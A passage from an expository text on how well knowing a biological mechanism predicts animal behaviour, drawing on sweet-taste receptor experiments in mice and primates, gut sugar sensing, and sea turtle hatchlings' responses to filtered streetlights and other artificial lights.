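Grace Zhao and colleagues (*Cell*, 2003) took on the harder task of changing the mechanism in a living animal and seeing whether its preferences changed accordingly. *Mammalian T1R3 sweet taste receptors* (Erlenbach, Ryba and colleagues, 2007), a patent application from the same group, describes the experiments in detail.

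The group first bred mice without T1R2, mice without T1R3 and mice without either. They recorded from a nerve that serves the tongue and measured preferences by counting licks during five-second presentations of a solution over a half-hour session. Mice that lacked one protein lost all preference for artificial sweeteners but kept a weak liking for natural sugars at concentrations above 300 millimolar, which is roughly 100 grams per litre for table sugar. Mice that lacked both proteins lost that liking too. All the mice responded normally to sour, salty and bitter solutions, so removing the proteins had not damaged their sense of taste in general.

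People can taste aspartame, neohesperidin dihydrochalcone (a synthetic sweetener) and the plant proteins monellin and thaumatin at concentrations below one millimolar, whereas rodents show no preference for them at concentrations 100 times higher. The human and rodent T1R proteins differ in more than 30% of their amino acids. T1R3 also helps detect amino acids, but T1R2 is involved only in sweet taste, so the group reasoned that T1R2 was especially likely to account for the difference between species. They predicted that giving the human T1R2 gene to mice that lacked their own would restore the animals' sweet taste and make it more like a human's.

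The researchers attached the human gene to the mouse's own control sequences, so that only the usual cells made the protein. The mice regained their sweet taste and became attracted to aspartame, thaumatin, monellin and glycyrrhizic acid, the sweet compound in liquorice. Each average in the behavioural tests came from only seven animals, but the researchers saw the effect in several independently produced lines of mice.

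The prediction failed for neohesperidin dihydrochalcone, to which the mice remained indifferent. Cultured cells with human T1R2 and mouse T1R3 did not respond to it either, whereas cells with both human proteins responded strongly. Winnig, Bufe and Meyerhof (2005) later found the same pattern when they mixed human and rat proteins (*Valine 738 and lysine 735 in the fifth transmembrane domain of rTas1r3*).

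| T1R2 from | T1R3 from | Aspartame | Sucrose, saccharin, stevioside | Cyclamate, neohesperidin dihydrochalcone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Response | Response | Response |
| Human | Rat | Response | Response | No response |
| Rat | Human | No response | No response | Reduced response |
| Rat | Rat | No response | Response | No response |

Winnig and colleagues traced the response to cyclamate and neohesperidin dihydrochalcone to the part of human T1R3 that crosses the membrane. If Zhao's group had known this in 2003, they could have predicted the exception too. But the third row of the table is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. Receptors that are wholly human or wholly rat respond to sucrose and saccharin, but rat T1R2 combined with human T1R3 responds to neither. The two proteins evidently have to fit each other as well as the sweetener, so a prediction made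 by adding up the binding sites on each protein would have been wrong.

The group also tested whether mice like sugar because of the sweet receptor itself or because of the cells that carry it. They engineered mice to make a modified opioid receptor in their sweet-sensing cells. The body's natural opioids do not activate this receptor, but synthetic drugs such as spiradoline do. The mice made the receptor only when given the antibiotic doxycycline, so the experimenters could compare the same animals with and without the receptor. The mice were indifferent to spiradoline when they lacked the receptor, but strongly attracted to nanomolar concentrations of it when they had the receptor. Control animals showed no interest even at 100 times the concentration that attracted the others, so an effect of the drug on the brain is unlikely to explain the attraction.

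The group reported the opioid experiment as the answer to a question and did not claim to have predicted the result. Still, anyone who believed that activity in sweet-sensing cells is enough to attract a mouse had to expect that result. This was a risky prediction. No mouse's ancestors ever encountered spiradoline, the drug does not resemble sugar, and ordinary mice ignore it, so selection history, resemblance and past behaviour would all have led an observer to expect indifference. The same is nearly true of the mice with human T1R2, since observers who knew that mice ignore aspartame had no reason to expect these mice to behave differently unless they also knew about the receptor.

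This evidence has some limits. The group published the prediction about human T1R2 together with its result, so readers have to take the group's word that the prediction came first, though reporting the exception makes this easier to believe. The group predicted which substances would attract the mice, but not how strongly, and did not offer them a choice between, for example, spiradoline and sugar. The tests lasted only five seconds, to minimise the effects of swallowing and learning. This ensured that one of the five conditions for a prediction from mechanism held, because other influences had little time to override the response to taste.

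### Aspartame in monkeys and lemurs

Evolution has changed the sweet receptor many times, so other species provide further tests. Humans, apes and Old World monkeys (those of Africa and Asia) can taste aspartame, but New World monkeys (those of Central and South America) cannot. In *Systematic analysis reveals novel insight into the molecular determinants of function, diversity*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe earlier experiments that compared the human receptor with that of the squirrel monkey, a New World species. The experiments showed that two positions in T1R2's amino acid chain matter for this difference.

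At position 142, humans have aspartic acid and squirrel monkeys have glutamic acid. The two differ by only one carbon atom and its two hydrogens, but this difference determines whether the receptor responds to aspartame at all. The amino acid at this position interacts with aspartame through a water molecule between them. At position 40, humans have serine and squirrel monkeys have threonine, and this difference changes how strongly the receptor responds.

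When Wang and colleagues compared the T1R2 sequences of many primates, they found aspartic acid at position 142 in all the Old World monkeys, apes and humans, and glutamic acid in the New World monkeys, which matches the behaviour exactly. This is weaker evidence that position 142 matters than the number of species suggests, because related species tend to inherit both their amino acids and their tastes from a common ancestor. One change in the ancestor of a whole group could have produced most of the pattern. The experiments that altered the receptor are better evidence.

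At position 40, humans and apes all have serine, but most other primates, including the squirrel monkey, have threonine. Behavioural tests suggest that this difference reduces sensitivity to aspartame, since monkeys respond only at higher concentrations than humans and apes do. An observer who mistook position 40 for a second on-off switch would instead conclude that monkeys with threonine there cannot taste aspartame at all. Knowing that part of the mechanism has changed may not be enough to predict how much the change matters.

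Lemurs belong to a separate branch of the primates, so they are a more independent test, and the forecast seems to fail for them. All three lemur species in the comparison have aspartic acid at position 142, and one of them, Coquerel's sifaka, also has the human amino acid at position 40. On this evidence lemurs should taste aspartame, but they showed no sensitivity to it in behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lemurs' receptor may respond to aspartame while something else, such as an aversion, hides the effect in their behaviour, or that other positions in the receptor also matter. Putting the lemur genes into cultured cells could distinguish these explanations. If the cells responded to aspartame, something outside the receptor would have to explain the behaviour, whereas no response would mean that two positions are too few to predict what the receptor does.

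Prediction fails more clearly for cyclamate. Researchers have identified seven amino acids in T1R3 that seem to form the pocket where cyclamate binds. All seven are the same in every primate that Wang and colleagues examined, apart from one change in a marmoset, but New World monkeys cannot taste cyclamate. A forecaster who knew only about the pocket would have expected them to taste it.

The same comparison also contains two predictions that nobody had tested when it appeared. The ability to taste brazzein, a sweet plant protein, seems to depend on the amino acid at position 537 of T1R3. Apes and Old World monkeys generally have the amino acid associated with tasting brazzein, but the western lowland gorilla does not. Ma's night monkey, a New World species, has it although its relatives do not. If the position matters as much as experiments on mouse receptors suggest, the night monkey should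 taste brazzein and the gorilla should not. Predictions based on the animals' relatives would be the reverse, so either result would be informative.

### Cats, otters and hummingbirds

Cats have a T1R2 gene that no longer works, so they cannot make a complete sweet receptor, which fits their indifference to sugar. This is a retrodiction, since people had noticed the indifference long before anyone looked at the gene. Mice without T1R2 still had a weak liking for very strong sugar solutions, which Zhao's group attributed to T1R3 working alone. Cats have an intact T1R3 gene, so a careful forecaster might have expected them to have a similar weak liking rather than complete indifference.

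Diet alone may not be enough to predict whether a carnivore can taste sugar, even though an animal that eats only meat, such as a cat, has little use for sweet taste. *Differentiated adaptive evolution, episodic relaxation of selective constraints, and pseudogenization of umami* (Liu, Walter and colleagues, 2014) notes that ferrets and Canadian otters are also strict carnivores, yet their T1R2 genes are intact. Their diet suggests that they would ignore sugar, but the gene suggests that they might well taste it.

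Liu and colleagues report that T1R2 was missing from every bird genome sequenced by then, whatever the bird ate. An observer who knew only the mammalian receptor would therefore predict that no bird tastes sugar. But hummingbirds live largely on nectar, and anyone who had watched them at a garden feeder could have refuted that prediction. In 2014, researchers led by Maude Baldwin explained how hummingbirds taste sugar. The birds still have T1R1 and T1R3, the pair of proteins that other animals use to detect amino acids, and in the hummingbird lineage this receptor has changed so that it responds to sugars.

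Predicting that an animal will not respond to something takes more knowledge than predicting that it will. One working receptor in the right cells was enough to attract Zhao's mice to spiradoline. But a missing receptor implies indifference only if the animal has no other way of detecting the same thing. Zhao's group checked this in mice by removing both T1R2 and T1R3, and found that no response to sugar remained. In birds, the gene sequences alone could not settle the question, because T1R1 was known only as an amino acid receptor.

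### The receptor structures of 2025

For more than twenty years after the sweet receptor was discovered, researchers had to infer its shape from related proteins and the effects of mutations. In 2025 several groups imaged the human receptor by cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs the shape of a frozen protein from many electron-microscope pictures. *The structure of human sweetness* (2025) describes the receptor with either sucralose or aspartame attached. *Structural and functional characterization of human sweet taste receptor* (2025) compares the receptor with and without sucralose and finds that sucralose binds only to the flytrap of T1R2.

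A third group, at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, studied the receptor with sucralose and with advantame, another synthetic sweetener. According to St. Jude's *Structural and functional studies uncover the mechanism behind sweet taste* (2025), the flytraps of the two proteins are packed tightly together when no sweetener is present. When a sweetener binds, a loop of T1R2 can push in between them and force them apart. The group calls this the "loose" state and thinks it is the fully active one. Chia-Hsueh Lee, who led the work, infers that molecules that stabilise the loose state should taste sweeter.

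Lee's inference is a forecast, and it goes further than Zhao's because it ranks sweeteners by strength. Chemists could test it by choosing molecules according to how well they should stabilise the loose state, making them, and having people taste them. The hit rate would be the share of these molecules that taste sweet. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 molecules of a suitable size is sweet. If ten out of 100 chosen molecules were sweet, using the structure would have made finding a sweet molecule a hundred times more likely.

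The 2025 publications describe the receptor structures as a basis for designing new sweeteners, but they do not report any found this way. Companies have little reason to publish their failed candidates, so a fair estimate of the hit rate may be slow to appear. The types of molecules among the hits would also matter, because chemists had already made neotame and advantame by modifying aspartame, without images of the receptor. If all the hits were further variants of known sweeteners, their resemblance to those sweeteners could explain the success about as well as the receptor structure could.

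Sweeteners also bind in too many places for one structure to cover them all. *Molecular Dynamics Insights into TAS1R2 Transmembrane Domain Activation* counts at least five potential binding sites on the receptor. Aspartame and neotame attach to the flytrap of T1R2, and natural sugars attach to the flytraps of both proteins. Cyclamate acts on the helices of T1R3, perillartine acts on those of T1R2, and brazzein depends on the connecting piece of T1R3. An image of the receptor with sucralose attached is therefore a good guide only for molecules that bind where sucralose does. How sweet proteins work is still unclear. *Structural and Energetic Determinants of Sweet Protein Recognition* notes that they are large and flexible. According to one model it describes, they act at a secondary site instead of fitting into a flytrap, and hold the receptor in its active shape.

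### Bitter aftertastes

Even a manufacturer that understood the sweet receptor perfectly could not predict from it alone whether people would enjoy a sweetener. Saccharin has a bitter aftertaste, which Erlenbach and colleagues attribute to bitter receptors of the T2R family, although they do not show the data. Whether a new compound will taste good therefore depends on some 30 bitter receptors as well as the sweet one. A company could in principle test the compound on all of them in cultured cells, but it would still need to know how the brain weighs a strong sweet signal against a weak bitter one.

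Artificial sweeteners may also differ from sugar in sweetness itself. Some taste cells carry T1R3 without T1R2. In cultured cells, T1R3 alone responded to sucrose at 500 millimolar but not at 300, and it did not respond to saccharin. Erlenbach and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why artificial sweeteners never taste as sweet as a very strong sugar solution. Sugar at that strength activates both kinds of cell, whereas an artificial sweetener activates only the cells with the complete receptor.

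### What the gut adds after two days

Suppose a sweetener has no aftertaste and is just concentrated enough that mice drink as much of it as of a sugar solution. The evidence from the tongue suggests the mice should have no preference between the two. Tan and colleagues tested this in 2020. According to *Learning of food preferences*, they gave mice two bottles for 48 hours, one with 600 millimolar glucose (about the sugar concentration of cola) and the other with 30 millimolar acesulfame K, an artificial sweetener. At first the mice drank similar amounts from each bottle, but by the end of the two days they strongly preferred the glucose.

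The forecast based on the tongue was right for the first few hours but wrong by the second day. The difference came from the gut. Tan and colleagues found that glucose infused directly into the intestine activated a group of nerve cells in the brainstem, while acesulfame K did not. The signal travels along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, and it disappeared when the researchers cut the nerve in the neck. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that when either the nerve cells that carry the signal or those that receive it were switched off, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar but were as attracted to sweet things as before. The immediate liking and the learned preference therefore depend on different circuits, and even complete knowledge of the first might not lead a researcher to suspect the second.

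Other work also supports a role for the gut but disagrees about the route. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, trace the preference to a type of nutrient-sensing cell in the gut. *Learning of food preferences* reports that mice stopped showing a learned preference for sucrose over sucralose when researchers silenced such cells with light. But the same review cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. Perhaps the gut has more than one way of signalling sugar to the brain. If so, a forecast based on the vagus nerve alone would have the same weakness as the forecast about birds.

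It is also uncertain how far these results apply to people. According to *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, sweetness and energy can reinforce food choices separately in rodents, but this does not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. What children drink depends on their parents, on habit and on what is in the fridge, and a two-day test with two unlabelled bottles leaves out these influences.

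Someone who knew only the selection history could correctly predict that mice would learn to prefer glucose to acesulfame K, since animals need energy and only glucose supplies it. But the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for two other substances. Tan and colleagues also used MDG, a modified form of glucose that the gut can take up but the body cannot burn. It activated the same brainstem cells, and mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K much as they had come to prefer glucose. Fructose supplies as much energy as glucose, but it did not activate the gut's sensor cells. Like the tongue, the gut detects certain molecules that used to come with energy, and a chemist can make a molecule that it detects but that supplies none.

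## Turtle hatchlings and artificial light

A sea turtle hatchling has to crawl the right way on its first try, whereas the mice that came to prefer glucose had two days to learn from what they drank. The hatchling digs its way out of the sand, usually at night, and immediately starts crawling. If it goes the wrong way, it may dry out or meet a predator before it reaches water. Its response to light is innate, so a forecaster hardly has to allow for learning. The response is also easy to measure, because researchers can put a hatchling on a flat surface and see whether it crawls towards a light. Biologists have used their knowledge of this response to predict which streetlights would be harmless, and a power company acted on one such prediction before anyone had tested it properly.

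### How hatchlings find the sea

Biologists call a hatchling's crawl from nest to water "seafinding". *Filtered Streetlights Attract Hatchling Marine Turtles* (Sella, Salmon and Witherington, 2006) describes two cues that guide it. Hatchlings crawl towards the brightest area (phototaxis) and away from anything that rises above the horizon, such as a dune with bushes on it. On a natural beach, both cues lead them to the sea.

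How much a light attracts hatchlings also depends on its wavelength, which determines its colour. Violet light has a wavelength of about 400 nanometres, green about 530, yellow about 580 and red above 620. Turtles can also see near-ultraviolet light, which has wavelengths just below 400 nanometres and is invisible to people. Hatchlings of every species tested are most attracted to short wavelengths.

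In *Seafinding revisited*, Celano, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) measured the light on the horizon at two nesting beaches, at 20-nanometre intervals from 340 to 600 nanometres. The seaward horizon was brighter than the landward one at every wavelength, with or without moonlight. A hatchling could therefore find the sea using any of these wavelengths. The light at the beach doesn't explain why short wavelengths work best, as it might if the sky over the sea were brighter only in blue.

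The shape of the bright area also affects where hatchlings go. According to Witherington (2022), in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?*, hatchlings in experiments move towards the middle of the brightest horizon, where low light extends over a broad span, rather than simply heading for the brightest point they can see.

### Why a lamp misleads them and the moon does not

Hatchlings still reach the sea under a full moon, even though it is often over the land. Witherington gives two reasons. The moon is usually higher than the horizon that hatchlings use to find their way, and its light passes through the atmosphere and brightens every direction, including the seaward one. A lamp looks bright only because it is close. It does little to light the rest of the surroundings, so it brightens the landward side but not the seaward side.

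To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the seaward horizon has a brightness of 10 and the landward horizon 5. Moonlight multiplies both by five, while a lamp behind the beach adds 20 to the landward side only.

| | Seaward | Landward | Hatchlings go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark night, no lamp | 10 | 5 | to the sea |
| Dark night, lamp | 10 | 25 | inland |
| Moonlit night, no lamp | 50 | 25 | to the sea |
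| Moonlit night, lamp | 50 | 45 | to the sea |

Real hatchlings also respond to silhouettes and don't add up brightness this neatly. But the example suggests that lamps should do the most damage on dark nights, and they seem to. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) compared Florida nests whose hatchlings had gone astray with nests whose hatchlings had not. The moon was on average 40% lit on the nights when hatchlings went astray and 60% lit on the other nights. This measure is rough because it doesn't account for clouds or whether the moon was up when the hatchlings emerged. The result also confirms a pattern that researchers had reported decades earlier, so it was not a demanding test of the theory.

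Lamps can disrupt hatchlings' crawl to the sea in two ways. Some hatchlings crawl steadily towards the lamp, which biologists call misorientation. Others wander or circle, which is disorientation in the narrow sense, although field reports often use that word for both. Sella and colleagues think hatchlings wander when the lamp and the natural cues are about equally strong, so that they respond to both and cannot settle on either. Hatchlings that crawl to the lamp when the sea horizon is also in view are in an evolutionary trap.

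### From Hooker to the road lights

Biologists knew about the hatchlings' response to light long before they reported harm from it. The earliest work on light and seafinding cited in *Response of turtle hatchlings to light emitting diodes at sea* (Wilson, Pendoley and colleagues, 2022) is Davenport Hooker's 1911 publication on young loggerheads. G. H. Parker followed in 1922 with a study of how young loggerheads crawl to the sea. In 1963 R. W. McFarlane reported that road lights had disoriented loggerhead hatchlings. No published warning from between 1911 and 1963 has turned up.

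Knowing that hatchlings crawl towards brightness would not have been enough for someone in, say, 1950 to predict that road lights would harm them, though the harm seems fairly easy to predict in hindsight. The rule is also compatible with hatchlings ignoring the lights, since they ignore the moon over the land, which is far more conspicuous than a distant lamp. To predict the harm, an observer also had to know that hatchlings compare broad, low stretches of horizon, and to work out that a lamp changes this comparison in a way the moon does not. The observer also had to be thinking about turtles when the road lights were installed.

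### A forecast about filtered streetlights

Later predictions were much more specific. In the early 1990s, Blair Witherington and Karen Bjorndal tested hatchlings in the laboratory with lights of a single wavelength. Green turtles, olive ridleys and hawksbills moved toward light at all wavelengths from 350 to 600 nanometres. Florida loggerheads moved toward light from 350 to 500 nanometres, but between 530 and 700 they were indifferent or crawled away.

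This led to a forecast that a streetlight emitting only the longer wavelengths would not affect loggerheads. High-pressure sodium lamps, the usual streetlights of the time, emit light both above and below 530 nanometres, and an orange plastic sheet can filter out the shorter wavelengths. The Florida Power and Light Company assumed that the forecast was right and fitted such sheets to hundreds of lamps along coastal roads in South Florida. According to Sella and colleagues, General Electric, which made filters, promoted them as "turtle friendly" without adequate testing.

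In earlier tests, one filter worked well with adult females coming ashore to nest, but a field experiment with hatchlings was inconclusive because the glow from nearby towns varied from night to night. Sella and colleagues therefore moved indoors, where they could control all the light, and tested two filters. The amber one removed wavelengths below 530 nanometres and the red one removed those below 570.

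In their first experiment, they released hatchlings five at a time in the middle of a round platform with 60 pockets along its edge. A light box beyond the edge imitated a 70-watt streetlight as seen from a nest. Thirty loggerheads and thirty green turtles took part in each condition. In darkness, the hatchlings scattered in all directions. With the light box on, they crawled strongly towards it, whether or not it had a filter.

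In a second experiment, which used only loggerheads, each hatchling crawled down a runway and turned left or right at the end, with a lamp on one side. When the lamp was as bright as a streetlight 60 metres away, 96% of the hatchlings turned towards it without a filter, 76% with the amber filter and 84% with the red one. At the brightness of a streetlight 40 metres away, the unfiltered lamp still attracted them, but neither filtered lamp had a statistically significant effect. Each trial had only 25 hatchlings, so even 17 turning towards the lamp would not have been statistically significant, and the filtered lamps may have been somewhat attractive at 40 metres too.

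The filters did help. When an unfiltered and a filtered lamp stood on opposite sides, most hatchlings chose the unfiltered one. Sella and colleagues then dimmed the unfiltered lamp in steps. At a hundredth of its original intensity the hatchlings showed no clear preference, and at a thousandth they preferred the lamp with the amber filter. So the filters reduced a streetlight's attraction very roughly as much as dimming it a hundredfold would. The power company, however, had forecast that a filtered lamp would not attract loggerheads at all.

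The most interesting result is that filtered lamps attracted hatchlings when they were dim and perhaps not when they were bright. Sella and colleagues explain this with a finding from Witherington's 1992 doctoral thesis that loggerheads were indifferent to long wavelengths, or avoided them, only when the light was fairly intense. In dim light they went to every wavelength. A streetlight 60 metres away may be too dim for a hatchling to distinguish colours. This is compatible with *Influences of artificial lighting on the seaward orientation of hatchling loggerhead turtles* (Witherington and Bjorndal, 1991), which found that a yellow-tinted lamp on a Florida beach did not affect the hatchlings' course to the sea at high intensity, while four other lamps disrupted it at both high and low intensity. *Visual wavelength discrimination by the loggerhead turtle* (Young, Salmon and Forward, 2012)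 later measured the dimmest yellow light that loggerhead hatchlings would crawl towards, so yellow attracts them at some intensities.

If this explanation is right, the forecast failed because it applied a rule about bright lights to dim ones. The thesis that had inspired the filters also contained the information needed to correct the forecast. The biologists knew the mechanism, including how the response changed with intensity, but the prediction that reached the power company left out that detail.

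The explanation also implies that a hatchling may ignore a filtered lamp near its nest, then become attracted to it after crawling away, when the lamp looks dimmer. Sella and colleagues therefore recommend testing a lamp at every brightness that a hatchling will encounter on its way to the water.

Sella and colleagues' indoor tests probably overstate how much a filtered lamp would misdirect hatchlings on a beach. The runway had no sea horizon at the other end and no dune behind it, so no other cue competed with the lamp. They suggest that filtered lamps might be acceptable on beaches backed by a tall, dark silhouette, if someone tests them there first.

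### Loggerheads in Florida and in Australia

Loggerhead hatchlings respond differently to yellow light in different places. Florida loggerheads strongly avoid bright yellow light at 600 nanometres, which no other species tested did. Fritsches (2012), in *Australian Loggerhead sea turtle hatchlings do not avoid yellow*, repeated the experiment in a Y-shaped maze with loggerhead and flatback hatchlings in eastern Australia. The Australian loggerheads went towards light at wavelengths from 365 to 600 nanometres. A forecast based on the Florida results would have wrongly predicted that they would avoid bright yellow light.

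Australian authorities therefore need their own tests. *To sea in the dark* (King, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six commercially available LED streetlights at Mon Repos, a dark Queensland beach, in February 2021. The researchers dug a circular trench ten metres across, released about 50 hatchlings at a time in the middle, and counted how many fell into each part of the trench. The lamp stood on a pole along the beach, between 25 and 100 metres away. They judged a lamp acceptable if at least 90% of the hatchlings still headed for the sea.

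A red lamp peaking at 625 nanometres passed every time, even with four units lit at once 25 metres away, although the brightest settings shifted the hatchlings' average direction. Four white lamps failed at 25 metres, and the strongest, at 70 watts, passed only at 100 metres. An amber lamp attracted 37% of the loggerheads at 25 metres but passed from 50 metres on. Flatbacks headed for the sea under the amber lamp at every distance, though they all came from a single clutch.

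The amber lamp therefore became less harmful with distance, whereas the filtered lamps in Florida seemed to become more attractive as they got dimmer. The difference fits what Fritsches found. If bright yellow light doesn't repel Australian loggerheads, an amber lamp should attract them more the brighter it looks. But the Queensland hatchlings could also see the sea, which may have attracted them more strongly than the more distant lamps did. An experiment that put hatchlings from both populations in the same maze would distinguish between these explanations.

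Red light has not always been safe in Queensland either. Fritsches found that an LED with its peak at 694 nanometres caused mild disorientation on the same coast, and other researchers found that hand-held red lights of 640 nanometres disrupted seafinding. Judged by wavelength alone, the lamp at 694 nanometres should have been safer than the one at 625. Perhaps the lamps differed in brightness or stood at different distances. A forecast based only on a lamp's colour leaves out something that affects how hatchlings respond.

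### What the retina detects and what steers the turtle

Researchers might hope to avoid all this testing by examining the turtle's eye. They can flash different wavelengths of light into it and record the retina's electrical response, a method called electroretinography. The dimmest flash that produces a response is the retina's threshold at that wavelength. They can also measure a behavioural threshold, which is the dimmest light that a hatchling will crawl towards when the alternative is darkness. If the light that excites the retina most also attracts the turtle most, the two methods should rank wavelengths in the same order.

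Retinal and behavioural thresholds rank wavelengths in nearly opposite orders for leatherback turtles. Trail and Salmon (2022) compare the two in *Experimental Analysis of Wavelength Preferences Shown by Hatchling Leatherback Sea Turtles*. The retina is most sensitive to wavelengths among the longest tested, whereas behaviour is most sensitive to wavelengths among the shortest. The behavioural thresholds also vary more across wavelengths than the retinal ones, spanning a range of more than a hundredfold.

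King and colleagues found that the retinas of Florida's leatherbacks and loggerheads respond most strongly to green light, at 520 to 540 nanometres, with a smaller peak at 380. Someone who had only these recordings would have advised a seaside town to avoid green lamps above all and worried less about violet ones. That advice would have been especially misleading for loggerheads, which start to lose interest in bright light at about the wavelengths where their retinas respond most strongly.

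Researchers have wrongly assumed before that retinal measurements match behaviour. In 1968 Nicholas Mrosovsky and Sara Shettleworth let green turtle hatchlings choose between a red and a blue light. The hatchlings preferred blue until the red light was 2.8 log units brighter, a factor of about 630. Retinal measurements suggested that red needed to be only 2 log units brighter, a factor of 100, to look equally bright. From the remaining factor of about 6, Mrosovsky and Shettleworth concluded that hatchlings like blue for its colour as well as its brightness. Their conclusion assumes that the retinal figure correctly measures how bright a light seems to a crawling turtle, and Trail and Salmon argue that it does not.

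Trail and Salmon tested whether leatherback hatchlings prefer ultraviolet light for its colour, using only behavioural thresholds. They placed an ultraviolet light of 380 nanometres in one arm of a Y-shaped maze and a blue-green light of 500 nanometres in the other. Both lights exceeded the behavioural threshold for their own wavelength by the same factor, about 2, 5 or 10 depending on the trial. Hatchlings that preferred ultraviolet for its colour should still have chosen it, but the 41 hatchlings showed no significant preference at any of the three levels. Trail and Salmon conclude that on dark nights short wavelengths attract leatherbacks more only because they look brighter. Each group had at most 14 hatchlings, and even 10 out of 14 choosing ultraviolet would not have counted as a significant preference, so the experiment could have missed a weak one. Trail and Salmon also allow that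 colour may matter at dusk or under a full moon.

If they are right, one could try to predict how strongly a lamp will attract hatchlings on a dark night from a single sum. For each wavelength λ, let I(λ) be the intensity of the light that reaches the turtle and T(λ) the behavioural threshold. The lamp's effective brightness would then be

B = Σ I(λ) / T(λ)

A wavelength with a threshold 100 times higher would still contribute to the sum, but with a hundredth of the weight. A filter should therefore make a lamp less attractive but not harmless, as Sella and colleagues found. The sum assumes that the effects of different wavelengths add, which experiments with one wavelength at a time cannot test. It also leaves out the Florida loggerheads' aversion to bright yellow, which would require some negative terms. Using retinal thresholds instead of T(λ) would give the wrong weights.

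Celano and colleagues note that green turtles and loggerheads can detect wavelengths longer than those that attract them most, and they propose that "dark noise" explains the difference. Light-sensitive cells sometimes produce these false signals when heat, rather than light, sets off their pigment. Pigments tuned to long wavelengths generally take less energy to set off, so they produce more false signals. These hardly matter in daylight, but they could easily mislead a hatchling comparing two dim horizons at night. The hatchling would do better to rely on cells tuned to short wavelengths. Celano and colleagues suggest that seafinding depends on such cells, a class of cones, and that these are unusually sensitive to dim light.

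So far this is a hypothesis that fits the known facts. It is in some tension with Trail and Salmon's point that vertebrates on dark nights see mainly with their rods, the other main type of light-sensitive cell. Researchers might test it by warming some hatchlings slightly. Heat increases dark noise, so the hatchlings should get worse at comparing dim horizons, more so at long wavelengths than at short ones.

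The sweet receptor predicted what mice would do better, at least for the first few seconds of tasting. Turtles use the retina for many things besides finding the sea, such as recognising food, and the recordings sum the activity of the whole retina. To predict where a hatchling will crawl, we need to know which cells the seafinding circuit uses, and at present the only practical way to learn that is to watch hatchlings crawl.

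### Lamps at sea

Observers had often seen hatchlings swimming around lights at sea. Hatchlings in the water steer by the direction of the waves and by an internal magnetic compass, so someone who knew this might expect lamps to stop affecting them at the shoreline. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* (Thums, Whiting and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment to track wild hatchlings around lights at sea, conducted in Western Australia.

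Researchers glued 0.65-gram transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and released them at the water's edge on two nights, half with a 400-watt lamp shining from a moored boat and half without. An array of 36 underwater receivers recorded their positions. Without the lamp, their tracks fanned out from the beach. With it, eight of the ten hatchlings with usable tracks swam to the light on the first night, and all six did so on the second. The researchers moved the lamp to the other side of the array between the two nights, so a current flowing towards it is an unlikely explanation. With the lamp on, hatchlings spent an average of 19.5 minutes in the array before swimming on, compared with 15.8 minutes without it. This delay kept them longer in shallow water, where many fish eat hatchlings.

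Wilson and colleagues used a similar array with flatback hatchlings and white LED lamps of 10 to 120 watts, and found a weaker effect. A lamp in the direction the hatchlings were swimming anyway did not change their course. Lamps placed elsewhere made their directions vary more, but changed the average direction only at 120 watts. Predators ate some of the hatchlings during the experiment, which reduced the sample. Hatchlings are evidently still attracted to light once they are in the water, but how far this overrides other cues seems to depend on the species, the lamp and its position.

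### Lighting rules and disoriented nests

Florida's guidance for towns and property owners reflects both the successes and shortcomings of the colour experiments. Witherington, Martin and Trindell sum it up in *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (2014) as "keep it long, keep it low, and keep it shielded", where "long" refers to wavelength. The state's criteria call for shielded, downward-pointing fixtures that emit light of 560 nanometres or more. McNally and colleagues report that few residents and businesses have adopted such lamps, and that even amber LEDs can disrupt hatchlings.

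They also show that the problem is still common. In Pinellas County, on Florida's Gulf coast, hatchlings emerged from 1,048 loggerhead nests between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of these nests (36%), the tracks of at least five hatchlings led the wrong way. The yearly figure ranged from 26% to 50% and tended to rise. For comparison, McNally and colleagues cite a statewide average of 3% in 2018. Only 39% of the disoriented hatchlings seem to have reached the water, though this is probably an underestimate because tides and beachgoers erase tracks. The study did not record which lamps were visible from each nest, so its data cannot show how much of the damage came from lamps that meet the state's criteria.

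Disorientation was less common at nests on the upper third of the beach, nearest the buildings, than at those in the middle (yearly averages of 29% and 49%). Someone who thought only about lamps might not have predicted this. McNally and colleagues suggest that dunes near the upper nests hide some of the lamps and provide a dark silhouette for hatchlings to crawl away from. The pattern is not entirely clear, because after they allowed for position and beach width, disorientation was slightly less common at nests farther from the nearest wall or dune.

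Witherington and colleagues also offer a rule that requires no knowledge of wavelengths. Any lamp that a person standing on the beach can see is likely to cause problems for turtles. This rule is much less precise than the forecast behind the orange filters, but it does not depend on the species, the population or the brightness used to test the hatchlings. Sella and colleagues describe a Florida coastal road with small LEDs set into its surface. Neither people nor instruments could detect the LEDs from the beach. Loggerhead hatchlings there crawled to the sea whether the LEDs were on or off, but their tracks scattered when the old pole lamps were on.

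## Forecasts made first and tested afterwards

Street lamps mislead turtle hatchlings by their brightness and colour, while roads, cars and solar panels mislead water insects by the polarisation of the light they reflect, which people hardly notice. Biologists understood this polarisation cue by the 1990s, so they could predict how insects would respond to a new surface before testing it. Neuroscientists have since made similar forecasts about responses to images that no animal had ever seen, and about what a fruit fly does when an experimenter switches on a chosen nerve cell.

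### How mayflies recognise water

Light vibrates at right angles to the direction in which it travels. Sunlight vibrates equally in all of these directions, whereas polarised light vibrates mainly in one. A flat, smooth surface such as a pond reflects horizontal vibrations better than others, so the reflected light is partly polarised horizontally. The degree of polarisation depends on the angle at which the light strikes the surface. At 53 degrees from the vertical, the Brewster angle for water, all the reflected light vibrates horizontally. Researchers measure the angle of vibration and the degree of polarisation, which runs from 0% for direct sunlight to 100% for light that vibrates in only one direction.

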